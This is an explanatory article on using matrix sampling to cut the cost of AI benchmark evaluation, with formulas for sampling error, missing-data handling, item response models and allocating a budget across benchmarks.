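# Matrix sampling for AI evaluation: giving each model only part of a benchmark battery and scoring it without bias

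## What matrix sampling is and how an AI evaluation differs from a school survey

Matrix sampling gives different test-takers different, randomly assigned parts of one pool of questions. Education authorities have used it for decades to find out what a population of students knows without making any student take the whole test. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the main US survey of school achievement, uses it, as do the international surveys TIMSS and PISA.

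AI developers also face tests that are too long. They measure a model with many benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, count 40 rows of language benchmarks in the published results for the model Qwen3.5 and 43 in those for Kimi K2.5. Before a release, developers run the same tests many more times to compare versions of a model during training, and the runs can cost thousands of dollars and take days. If each model answered only a random part of the questions, the cost would fall roughly in proportion. It is harder to tell whether the scores would stay unbiased and precise enough to use.

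### The response matrix

Every AI evaluation produces a table called the response matrix, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI measurement. The table has one row per model and one column per item (a single question or task), and each cell holds a score. The score is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, though some benchmarks give partial credit. The battery is the full set of items, usually from several benchmarks, that a lab would run if cost did not matter.

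Here is a battery of ten items, four on coding and six on mathematics, with invented scores for five models:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Model 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| Model 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Model 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 40% |
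| Model 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30% |

To save money, the lab cuts the battery into blocks, fixed groups of items that it always assigns together. Block A holds items 1 and 2, block B items 3 and 4, and so on to block E. It then gives each model a form, meaning the set of blocks that this model will answer. In this case a form has three blocks, the lab draws lots to decide which model gets which form, and every block goes to three models:

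| | Form | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score on form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | A, C, D | 1 | 1 | | | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | | | 83% |
| Model 2 | A, B, D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | | | 1 | 0 | | | 67% |
| Model 3 | A, C, E | 1 | 0 | | | 0 | 1 | | | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Model 4 | B, C, E | | | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | | | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Model 5 | B, D, E | | | 0 | 0 | | | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 17% |

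The lab now collects 30 answers instead of 50. The average over all five models changes only from 52% to 50%, but Model 5 drops from 30% to 17% because its form happens to leave out two of the three items it can solve. Such errors largely cancel in a group average but not in a single model's score, and this causes most of the difficulty in adapting matrix sampling from schools to AI.

### Why a cell is empty

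The gaps in the second table are planned missing data because the lab left those cells empty under a rule it set in advance. Other gaps arise by accident or by someone's choice, and how an analyst can safely treat a gap depends on its cause. The usual classification of missing data comes from the statistician Donald Rubin, as *Three Sample Estimates of Fraction of Missing Information* recounts.

Scores are missing completely at random (MCAR) when the chance that a score is missing doesn't depend on any score, observed or unobserved. Assigning forms at random before any model runs makes the missing scores MCAR. *Planned missing data in early literacy interventions* applies the same reasoning to studies in which researchers, before the study begins, randomly choose which participants will take an expensive test.

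Scores are called missing at random (MAR), a confusing name, when whether a score is missing depends only on scores and other facts that the analyst has. Suppose a lab runs an expensive benchmark of long software tasks only on models that passed 60% on a cheap coding test, and keeps the coding scores. Weaker models are then more likely to lack a score on the long tasks, but among models with the same coding score, a missing score gives no further information about ability.

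Scores are missing not at random (MNAR) when the chance that a score is missing depends on the score itself, even after accounting for all the observed data. This happens when a developer runs a benchmark privately and leaves the result out of the release report because it dislikes the result.

Real cases can be hard to classify. LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, has grown over time, so older models ran on 713 or 880 problems and newer ones on all 1,055, leaving the table of results 88.8% full. If the gaps depend only on release date, and the analyst uses release date in scoring, they meet Rubin's definition of missing at random (MAR). Stanford AIMS Lab's view that the gaps are not missing at random, because newer models tend to be more capable, therefore seems too strict. But an analyst who ignores release date can't assume the gaps are MAR.

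The crudest way to handle gaps is to delete every incomplete row. According to *Principled missing data methods for researchers*, 97% of the studies with evident missing data in 11 education and psychology journals from 1998 to 2004 used this method or pairwise deletion, which drops a row only from calculations that involve its missing values. Deleting the incomplete rows in the second table above would leave no models. Matrix sampling therefore needs methods that can use incomplete rows.

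Full information maximum likelihood (FIML) finds the parameter values, such as each benchmark's mean score and the correlations between benchmarks, that make the observed scores most probable. It uses whatever scores each model has, without filling in the missing ones.

Multiple imputation (MI) fills each empty cell several times with random draws from a statistical model, which gives several complete tables. The analyst computes an estimate from each table and combines the estimates. The margin of error accounts for how much the estimates differ between tables.

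An item response model estimates the probability of a correct answer from the test-taker's latent (unobserved) ability and the properties of the item. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) applies a version to AI in which the probability that model *i* solves item *j* is 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a*ⱼ*θ*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ))), up to a scaling constant. Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's easiness, and *a* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Because the formula accounts for each item's easiness, it can place models that answered different forms on one scale.

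An item response model can work with either way of handling missing data. Qu and colleagues fit theirs by adding up the likelihood over only the observed cells, which is the principle behind FIML.

### From item sampling to planned missing data

The idea goes back to Frederic Lord, a test theorist who published with the Educational Testing Service. In *Estimating Norms by Item Sampling*, Lord (1961) compared two ways to estimate the distribution of scores on a 70-item test in a population of 1,000 people. The first plan gives the whole test to 100 of them, and the second gives all 1,000 people seven items each. Both plans collect 7,000 answers. On real data, the second plan came slightly closer to the true distribution in most cases. The result, later published in a journal as Lord (1962), makes sense because the first plan collects no answers from the other 900 people.

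So the gain came from spreading a fixed number of answers over more people. Lord (1965), in *Item Sampling in Test Theory and in Research Design*, stated explicitly that the studies that could benefit were typically those concerned with group means. A lab with six models to score cannot spread its answers over 600, so its only saving comes from running fewer items, with some loss of precision.

NAEP at first used a simple form of matrix sampling. According to the American Institutes for Research, the organisers divided the pool into separate booklets of about 45 minutes and gave everyone in a testing session the same one. No student answered items from two different booklets, so nobody could compute how those items correlated, and students were always tired when they reached the items at the end of a booklet. In the 1983–84 assessment, NAEP moved to balanced incomplete blocks, a layout from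 experimental design that Lord had recommended for tests. Each block of items now appeared with every other block in at least one booklet, and blocks changed position from booklet to booklet. Messick (1984), in *Response to Changing Assessment Needs*, presented the redesign as a way to cover four subject areas in each wave within a fixed budget. NAEP still builds its forms on this principle, now mostly on screens, and takes about an hour and a half of each student's time, according to *Student Test Form and Booklet Block Design* from NCES, the US education statistics agency.

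The 1984 redesign also introduced item response models. Many students had answered only a dozen or so reading items, and the standard method could not estimate ability for some of them because they had got every item right or scored below the level of guessing. NAEP's statisticians gave up on individual scores and directly estimated the distribution of ability in each group, which was all the survey had to report. A lab that wants to know how good one particular model is cannot use this solution.

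Psychologists developed similar designs for long questionnaires. In *Planned missing data designs in psychological research*, Graham, Taylor and colleagues (2006) describe a three-form design, which they call a kind of matrix sampling. The researcher splits the questions into four blocks, which Lang, Moore and Grandfield (2020) label X, A, B and C in *A novel item-allocation procedure for the three-form planned missing data design*. Everyone answers X, and each form leaves out one of the other three. If the blocks are equal in size, each person answers three quarters of the questions, so the study covers a third more questions than any one person answers. Graham and colleagues also describe a two-method design, in which everyone takes a cheap, rough measure and only a few people also take an expensive, better one. An AI lab does much the same when it grades all answers automatically and sends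 a random few to human experts.

### Few models and many items

| | School survey | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Test-takers | Thousands of students | Usually tens of models |
| Items | Perhaps 150 to 200 | Thousands, sometimes tens of thousands |
| Result needed | Averages and spreads for groups | An accurate score for each of a few models |
| Ties between test-takers | Nearly independent, apart from schoolmates | Families of closely related models |
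| Fatigue | Students tire, so item position matters | Models do not tire |
| Limit on the length of a form | Time in class | Money and computing time |

In the school survey TIMSS 2007, the eighth-grade mathematics test had 215 items in 14 blocks, and each student received two blocks, or about 31 items. Gonzalez and Rutkowski write in *Principles of multiple matrix booklet designs and parameter recovery in large-scale assessments* that surveys of this kind give up precision for individuals to cover more of the subject, and that their designs are rarely the best for reporting on individuals. By a rough calculation, if a student could solve half of the pool, the percentage correct on 31 random items would have a standard error of about 8 points. That error is too large for the score to be useful as one child's mark, but it largely averages out over thousands of students.

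AI evaluations usually have far more items than models, whereas school surveys have far more students than items. Stanford AIMS Lab lists response matrices of 48 models by 12,257 items for MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, and 19 by 1,792 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) uses 18 models and 61,498 prompts. Some studies have many more models. Qu and colleagues, for example, use results for 2,211 models from a public leaderboard of open models, but a lab choosing between a few candidates has far fewer of its own.

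This shape makes individual scores more precise. Models do not tire, and an item's position has no effect if each item starts a new conversation, so a form can be far longer than a child could complete. If a model would solve half of a 10,000-item battery and answers a random 1,000 of the items, its score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, compared with 8 for the student.

Having few models makes it harder to estimate the difficulty of each item. In a country that tests 4,200 students, the TIMSS design gives each item to about 600 of them, enough to estimate its difficulty well. If 18 models each answered a random tenth of a battery, the average item would get fewer than two answers, too few for any method to estimate its difficulty. Labs therefore use reference models, which have already answered all or nearly all of the battery, to learn about the items, and then score the target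 models, which answer only their forms.

The rows of the table are also not all independent evidence. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, has 128 rows in Stanford AIMS Lab's collection, but they come from 42 models combined with 31 scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools. Zeng and Papailiopoulos merged near-duplicate variants in their data because one variant's scores could otherwise be inferred almost directly from another's. Students in one school also resemble each other, but a survey draws from many schools, whereas a lab may be testing four versions of a single model.

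### Public score tables are already sparse

AI evaluation results already have gaps. The largest public collection of results, Every Eval Ever, covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026, *Every Eval Ever*). *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined the much smaller part that has results for individual items, which covers 165 models and 36 benchmarks. Only 15% of the possible model-benchmark pairs had results, and 59% of the pairs of models had no benchmark in common.

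Aggregate scores are also sparse. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gathered published results for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and found scores for only 4,493 of the 59,408 model-benchmark pairs, or 7.6%. After they merged duplicates and dropped the rows and columns with the fewest results, the remaining table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks was 23.3% full. Some scores are missing even when a team tries to run every model on every benchmark. *Coresets Before Score Sets* reports 4.29% of cells missing, partly because some models had become unavailable.

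These gaps are not random. Helm and colleagues observe that which models are run on which benchmarks correlates with the developer, the release date and the expected performance. Stanford AIMS Lab adds two other reasons for the gaps: cost, and the fact that closed models cannot run on benchmarks requiring local execution. Scores are concentrated among popular models on popular benchmarks, and much of the rest of the table is empty. The existing scores also come from different test set-ups, which can matter as much as the gaps. Batzner and colleagues cite one model, LLaMA 65B, with published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same benchmark.

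Such tables would be easier to use, even with only 15% of their cells filled, if a lab drew the cells at random and tested every model under the same set-up. With a battery of 10,000 items, each model would answer about 1,500, spread over every benchmark, and any two models would have about 225 items in common.

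## Choosing the score to estimate and the number of items to run

Whether 1,500 of 10,000 items are enough depends on what the lab wants to know. It may want to estimate the score the model would have got on the whole battery, measure how well the model handles that kind of task in general, or only find out whether it beats last week's version. Each goal requires its own calculation, and the number of items needed can differ greatly.

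### Five possible targets

Fixed-battery accuracy is the score a model would get if it answered every item in the battery. Generalized accuracy is the score it would get on the wider population of items that the battery represents. The distinction comes from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards agency. The report uses the term "benchmark accuracy" for the score on a fixed set of questions. A lab comparing its model with published results on the same questions needs fixed-battery accuracy. A hospital choosing a model to answer medical questions needs generalized accuracy, because the particular questions in a benchmark don't matter to it.

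The choice of score can change the conclusion of a comparison. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same work, two models can differ significantly in accuracy on the fixed questions but not in generalized accuracy. Estimates of generalized accuracy have a wider margin of error because they must account for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark.

Item response models estimate latent ability, which is useful when AI models have answered different forms or when the benchmarks change over the years. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes a Progress Index, which its *AI Trends* describes as an item response estimate of general capability across its evaluations. To convert an ability estimate into a percentage, an analyst has to choose a set of items and calculate what share of them a model of that ability would solve.

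Labs often care more about the difference between two models' scores, such as those of a new version and the one it would replace, than about either score alone. They may also want the average score of a group of models. If a team trains 20 checkpoints (saved intermediate versions of a model) with a new mix of data and 20 with the old mix, it can judge the new mix by comparing the two averages, without an accurate score for any one checkpoint.

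### The sampling error of one model's score

Suppose a model answers *n* items, drawn at random from a battery of *N*, and gets a share *p* of them right. For generalized accuracy the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula for items scored right or wrong. For items with partial credit, the variance of the scores replaces *p*(1 − *p*). The formula treats the battery as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions.

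For fixed-battery accuracy, the lab multiplies this error by √(1 − *n*/*N*). The only uncertainty is about the items that the model did not answer, and it shrinks to nothing as the form grows to cover the whole battery. For a model with 70% accuracy and a battery of 10,000 items, the errors in percentage points are:

| Items run | Error for fixed-battery accuracy | Error for generalized accuracy |
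|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| 1,000 | 1.37 | 1.45 |
| 2,000 | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| 5,000 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.46 |

Running 2,000 items instead of 10,000 raises the error for generalized accuracy from 0.46 to 1.02 points. The relative efficiency, meaning the variance under full administration divided by the variance under the reduced design, is 0.2, the same as the share of items run. Relative efficiency isn't useful for fixed-battery accuracy, because running the full battery leaves no sampling error to compare with, so the lab has to decide how large an error it will accept.

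It can then calculate how many items it needs. An error of *e* requires *n*₀ = *p*(1 − *p*)/*e*² items for generalized accuracy and *n*₀/(1 + *n*₀/*N*) for fixed-battery accuracy. At 70% accuracy, an error of 1 point requires 2,100 items for generalized accuracy and 1,736 of the 10,000 for fixed-battery accuracy. Sampling saves a much smaller share of the items on small benchmarks. With only 500 items, fixed-battery accuracy requires 404 of them for an error of 1 point and 256 for an error of 2 points.

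Estimating the difference between two models' scores takes more items than estimating one score with the same precision. If each model answers its own random 2,000 items, the error of the difference is √(0.92² + 0.92²), or 1.3 points. Reducing it to 1 point takes almost 3,000 items per model. Giving both models the same items usually reduces this error, since items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

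The table assumes that a model would give the same answer to the same item every time. Most don't, so it makes more sense to define fixed-battery accuracy as the average over many runs of the whole battery. The variance of the estimate then has two parts:

(1 − *n*/*N*) *V*/*n* + *E*/*n*.

Here *V* is the variance between items in the model's chance of success, and *E* is the average variance between runs of one item. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a formula of this form for a fixed benchmark. The correction for a finite battery applies only to *V*, because running every item once doesn't remove the random variation between runs. For right-or-wrong scores, *V* and *E* add up to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 at 70% accuracy. If a third of that is variance between runs, the error is 0.95 points with 2,000 items and 0.26 points with the full battery. If all of it were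 variance between items, the errors would be 0.92 points and zero.

### Items that come in families

All of these formulas assume that the lab draws items one by one. Many benchmarks contain families of related items, such as several questions about one passage, and a lab that draws whole families learns less than the number of items suggests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error rose from 0.44 points to 1.34 when the calculation allowed for these clusters.

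The textbook correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items from each family and *ρ* is the correlation between items in the same family. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested how well such corrections predict the error of real evaluations. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by varying the names and numbers in a few hundred templates. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when 100 problems came from ten templates, with ten variants of each.

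The textbook formula predicted an error 2.8 times as large, but the measured ratio on held-out data was 3.5. Most of the shortfall arose because the formula leaves out the size of the pool. The 100-template design used a large share of the available templates, which made its error unusually small. When Qiu included the corrections for finite pools, the predicted ratio was 3.49, close to the measured 3.52.

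On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from 12 Python projects, the families matter less. Scores estimated from 40 random tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, compared with 9.0 for 20 tasks from each of two projects. The 40 concentrated tasks therefore gave about as much precision as 26 random ones. Results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict the typical ratio within 3%, so a lab with old results for the same benchmark can plan without running a pilot.

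### Why group averages need so few items per model

Lord found that giving seven items to each of 1,000 people can beat giving 70 items to each of 100, and a short calculation shows why. Let *B* be the variance of true scores between people and *W* the variance of a single answer around a person's true score. If *N* people answer *k* random items each, the variance of the group average is *B*/*N* + *W*/(*Nk*). Both plans collect the same number of answers, *Nk*, so *W*/(*Nk*) is the same. The gain comes entirely from *B*/*N*, the error due to testing only some of the population, which falls as more people take part.

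Jewsbury (2026), in *Group-Level Inference with Micro-Assessments*, extends the argument to latent ability. Jewsbury works at Duolingo, a language-learning company with millions of users and a reason not to take up much of their time. The standard error of a group's mean ability is approximately

√((*σ*² + 1/(*kI*)) / *N*),

where *σ*² is the variance of ability in the population and *I* is the average information from one item. *I* depends on how sharply the items separate strong test-takers from weak ones and on how well their difficulty suits the group:

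*I* ≈ 1.7*a* / √(2π*v*) × exp(−*d*² / 2*v*).

Here *a* is the sharpness of the items, *d* is the gap between average ability and average difficulty, and *v* is *σ*² plus the variance of item difficulty plus 1/*a*².

Jewsbury checked the formula by simulation, with *σ*², *a* and the variance of difficulty all set to 1 and average ability equal to average difficulty. *I* is then about 0.39. The formula gives an error of 0.060 standard deviations of ability for 1,000 people with one item each, and 0.103 for 100 people with 40 items each, so the first design is more precise with a quarter of the answers. The simulated errors agreed with the formula. Longer forms soon stop helping much, since an error of 0.05 takes about 500 people with ten items each and still takes about 400 with 100 items each. Badly chosen items do more harm. If the average item is two standard deviations too hard for the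 group, *I* falls by almost half.

A second test used real answers from the 2005 NAEP mathematics assessment of eighth-graders. Jewsbury took 9,542 students who had each answered at least 30 items from a pool of 143, and estimated mean ability for the whole group and five subgroups. Jewsbury then repeatedly drew 250, 500 or 1,000 students from each group, kept between one and 30 of each student's answers, and estimated the mean again. The average estimate stayed within 0.010 of the full-data value on the ability scale, even with one answer per student. Samples of 250 students needed roughly nine items each to match the precision of 1,000 students with one item each.

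This is good evidence that short forms reproduce the result of long ones, but weaker evidence that either result is right. The full-data value came from the same statistical model, which assumes that ability follows a normal curve, and the simulation generated its data from that curve too. Jewsbury acknowledges both points and notes that the assumption matters most when each person answers a single item.

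For a handful of AI models, several of the conditions fail:

- The formula needs people drawn independently from a population, but there is no obvious population from which a lab has drawn its six candidates, and related models count for less than their number. If 20 checkpoints come from four training runs and checkpoints of the same run have a correlation of 0.8, the correction for clusters makes them worth about five independent models.
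- Nobody can check from six scores whether ability follows a normal curve, and with one item per model the result would rest almost entirely on that assumption.
- Jewsbury treats the properties of the items as already known, so the formula leaves out the error from estimating them, which is larger when a lab has only a few reference models.
- The formula is a large-sample approximation, and six models are not a large sample.

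A lab can still run fewer items per model if it wants only the average of the particular models it has. Those models aren't a sample from a population, so *B*/*N* disappears and only the total number of answers matters. Suppose each of 20 checkpoints answers its own random 100 items from the battery of 10,000, at 70% accuracy. Each checkpoint's score has an error of 4.6 points, too large for choosing between them, but the average of all 20 has an error of only 1.0 point. This calculation needs no assumption about how the checkpoints are related, because the lab draws their items independently. It would fail if all 20 answered the same 100 items, because most of the errors would then go in the same direction. The result also applies only to these 20 checkpoints. Whether the same data mix would help in another training run is a question about a population of runs, and four runs provide little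 evidence about it.

### What evaluation runs cost

The budget depends on the price per item as well as the number of items, and prices differ greatly. A multiple-choice answer of 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) costs one cent at $50 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Fable 5.1 in Artificial Analysis (2026). An agentic task, in which the model takes many steps using tools, often costs over a dollar.

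| Benchmark | Items | One full run | Per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Pro (tasks on websites) | 300 | $166–$800 | $0.55–$2.67 |
| SWT-bench (writing tests that expose bugs) | 500 | $460–$810 | $0.92–$1.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 500 | $715–$935 | $1.43–$1.87 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (bugs with images) | 517 | $641–$2,270 | $1.24–$4.39 |
| GAIA (research questions that need tools) | 165 | $122–$1,305 | $0.74–$7.91 |
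| Commit0 (writing software libraries) | 54 | $64–$674 | $1.19–$12.48 |
| AA-Briefcase (multi-week office projects) | 91 | about $1,600–$2,000 | $17.79–$22.30 |
| PaperBench (replicating research papers) | 20 | about $9,500 | about $475 |

*WebArena-Pro* (2026) reports the costs of its own 300 tasks. The five rows from SWT-bench to Commit0 come from *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which uses June 2026 prices for three leading models from a public leaderboard. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported AA-Briefcase prices per task for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are multiplied here by the number of tasks. The PaperBench price comes from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, and is based on the older model o1.

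Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. In June 2026, a full run cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder. Cost depends as much on the model as on the benchmark. That month, the average cost per index task ranged from $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to $3.25 for Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The cost per task has been rising for top models. Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task in September, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* now lists $10.85, after a revision of the index.

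Repeating runs multiplies these costs. According to the Hugging Face article, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 task runs, covering nine models and nine agent benchmarks. Running each task eight times would have raised the cost to about $320,000. The article also reports that evaluating all 2,464 model checkpoints released by the Pythia research project could cost more than training the models.

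### Dividing a budget between benchmarks

Suppose a lab wants a weighted average over several benchmarks. Benchmark *j* has weight *wⱼ*, its scores have standard deviation *sⱼ*, and each item costs *cⱼ*. If the lab runs *nⱼ* items from benchmark *j*, the variance of the weighted average is the sum of *wⱼ*²*sⱼ*²/*nⱼ*, and the total cost is the sum of *cⱼnⱼ*. The lab wants the smallest variance it can get for a fixed budget.

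The standard method, Lagrange multipliers, adds *λ* times the cost to the variance and sets the derivative for each *nⱼ* to zero:

−*wⱼ*²*sⱼ*²/*nⱼ*² + *λcⱼ* = 0, so *nⱼ* is proportional to *wⱼsⱼ*/√*cⱼ*.

At this point, one more dollar reduces the variance by the same amount whichever benchmark the lab spends it on. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the derivation for items of equal cost, where the result is called Neyman allocation. *Index-Assisted Stratified Sampling for Online Aggregation* (2026), a paper on database queries, derives the version with unequal costs.

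A lab has $110 to estimate a model's average score on two equally weighted benchmarks. The model's accuracy is 70% on both, but an item costs $0.01 on one and $1 on the other. The error is smallest when the number of items from each benchmark is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per item. The square roots are 0.1 and 1, so the best split is ten cheap items for every expensive one, or 1,000 and 100, which gives a standard error of 2.4 points. Running about 109 items from each benchmark gives 3.1 points, as does splitting the money equally to run 5,500 cheap items and 55 expensive ones. Reaching 2.4 points with equal numbers of items would cost about $184.

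The rule ignores the size of each benchmark, which rarely matters. For fixed-battery accuracy, the correction for a finite pool subtracts *wⱼ*²*sⱼ*²/*Nⱼ* from each benchmark's variance. This does not depend on *nⱼ*, so the best proportions stay the same. If the rule asks for more items than a benchmark contains, the lab runs the whole benchmark and divides the remaining money among the others by the same rule.

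The best division of tasks between benchmarks can differ between models. In the figures from Shi and colleagues, a Commit0 task costs almost nine times as much as a SWE-bench Verified task for a Claude 5 model, so with equal weights and standard deviations the lab should run about one Commit0 task for every three from SWE-bench. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Commit0 tasks are cheaper than SWE-bench tasks, so the lab should run slightly more of them. A lab that wants to give every model the same number of tasks from each benchmark can use average costs and accept a small loss of efficiency.

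Costs usually matter more than standard deviations. For right-or-wrong items the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 0.50 at 50% accuracy, 0.46 at 70% and 0.30 at 90%, while the costs in the table above differ by a factor of several hundred. Allowing for standard deviations alone may gain little. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) divided a knowledge benchmark into five groups of items and used a small model to predict how much a larger model's results would vary within each group. Sampling the groups in proportion to their size reduced the squared error to 91% of that from simple random sampling, and allowing for the predicted variation reduced it to about 84%.

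A small pilot can give misleading estimates of the standard deviations. A model with 90% accuracy has about a one in three chance of getting all ten pilot items right. If it does, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and the rule assigns that benchmark no further items. *TS-Neyman* (2026) avoids this by drawing standard deviations at random from values that are plausible given the data so far, and updating them as results come in. A simpler remedy is to take the standard deviations from reference models and never use a value below, say, 0.3.

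Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine benchmarks with 5,156 questions and tasks in all. Of these, 3,000 belong to AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge whose accuracy score has a weight of 10% in the index, and only 70 to Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific tasks with a weight of 15%. With 50% accuracy and one run of each item, AA-Omniscience contributes 0.09 points of error to the index and Terminal-Bench-Science contributes 0.90, counting both as samples from wider populations. Cutting AA-Omniscience to 300 questions would raise its contribution to only 0.29 points, while halving Terminal-Bench-Science would raise its contribution to 1.27. The lab can therefore cut large benchmarks of short questions with little added error, but it saves the least per item on them, and the expensive agent benchmarks are mostly small already.

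### Weighting the scores after unequal sampling

Once the lab has run different shares of different benchmarks, it must compute each benchmark's accuracy separately and then apply the weights it chose in advance. Pooling the answers can give a different score. Suppose a model gets 90% on the 1,000 cheap items and 50% on the 100 expensive ones. The equally weighted score is 70%, but pooling all 1,100 answers gives 86%.

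The same problem arises inside a benchmark if some items had a higher chance of selection than others. Suppose a benchmark has 400 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and the lab runs 40 easy and 50 hard. The model solves 36 of the easy tasks and 10 of the hard ones, which is 51% of those it tried. Each easy task had a one in ten chance of selection, so it counts for ten tasks. Each hard task had a one in two chance, so it counts for two. The estimate is (36 × 10 + 10 × 2)/500, or 76%. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which divides each score by the item's probability of selection and is unbiased as long as none of the probabilities is zero.

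In a SWE-bench experiment, Qiu chose projects with equal probability, regardless of how many tasks each contained, and drew the same number of tasks from each. The plain average of 40 tasks came out 3 to 4 points too low. Post-stratification, which sorts the tasks into groups (here by difficulty) and weights each group by its share of the full benchmark, removed most of this bias. It also reduced the standard deviation to about 5.5 points, below the 7.1 points for the plain average of 40 random tasks. No weighting could fully correct the design that took all 40 tasks from one project, because nine of the 12 projects had too few tasks to be chosen.

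### Repeating an item or adding a new one

Running an item several times averages out the luck of a single run but gives no information about other items. With *K* runs of each of *n* items, the variance for generalized accuracy is (*V* + *E*/*K*)/*n*. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items, so that *V* is 1/12 and *E* is 1/6. Two runs per item then reduce the variance by a third and four runs by half, but even unlimited runs cannot reduce it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of items halves the variance and takes the same number of runs as running each original item twice.

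If the lab can make *T* runs in total, then *n* is *T*/*K* and the variance becomes (*KV* + *E*)/*T*. It is lowest when *K* is 1, whatever the values of *V* and *E*. The correction for a finite battery does not change this. Running a new item is therefore better than repeating an old one, as long as the new item costs no more than a repeat and the battery still has unused items.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports an experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, in which differences between items made up about 80% of the variance. Running every item three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of spending the money on new items first and then, once the items had run out, on different wordings of the prompt.

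How much results vary between questions, and between repeated runs of the same question, depends on the benchmark. NIST compared two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but varied more between questions. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, results varied more from run to run. Repeating questions would therefore help more on the logic set, though still less than adding new questions at the same price.

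Repeating items becomes a better use of money than adding new ones when each new item has a fixed cost, such as setting up a software environment or paying an expert to write a marking guide. If the fixed cost is *f* and each run costs *r*, the best number of runs per item is √(*fE*/(*rV*)). In Miller's case *E*/*V* is 2, so if an environment costs eight times as much to set up as to run once, the best number is four runs per item.

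Repeat runs are also useful once the model has answered every item, which soon happens on a benchmark of 66 tasks. The lab can then concentrate the repeats on items with unpredictable results. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, proposes running every item a few times, then adding runs in proportion to each item's estimated standard deviation. The pilot is again the weakness, because a model that solves a task 90% of the time has a 43% chance of succeeding in all of its first eight runs. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the task would get no more runs. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) also warns that short pilots provide limited evidence about each task.

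Even if a lab spends most of its budget on new items, repeating a few is useful because the repeats show how much the model's results vary between runs. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreements between runs of the same task to bound the error of the overall score. With 1,100 outputs per model configuration on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the resulting confidence intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction in width of 31%.

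If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token and the lab can see the probabilities of the options, the lab can avoid noise between runs entirely by using the probability of the correct option as the score. Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test and can turn noise between runs into larger differences between items, which repeated runs cannot remove.

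Some scores are defined over repeated runs of the same item. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, success can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% if the agent has to succeed in all eight runs, according to the Hugging Face article. A lab that wants to measure this kind of reliability has to run each item several times, so it can save money only by running fewer items.

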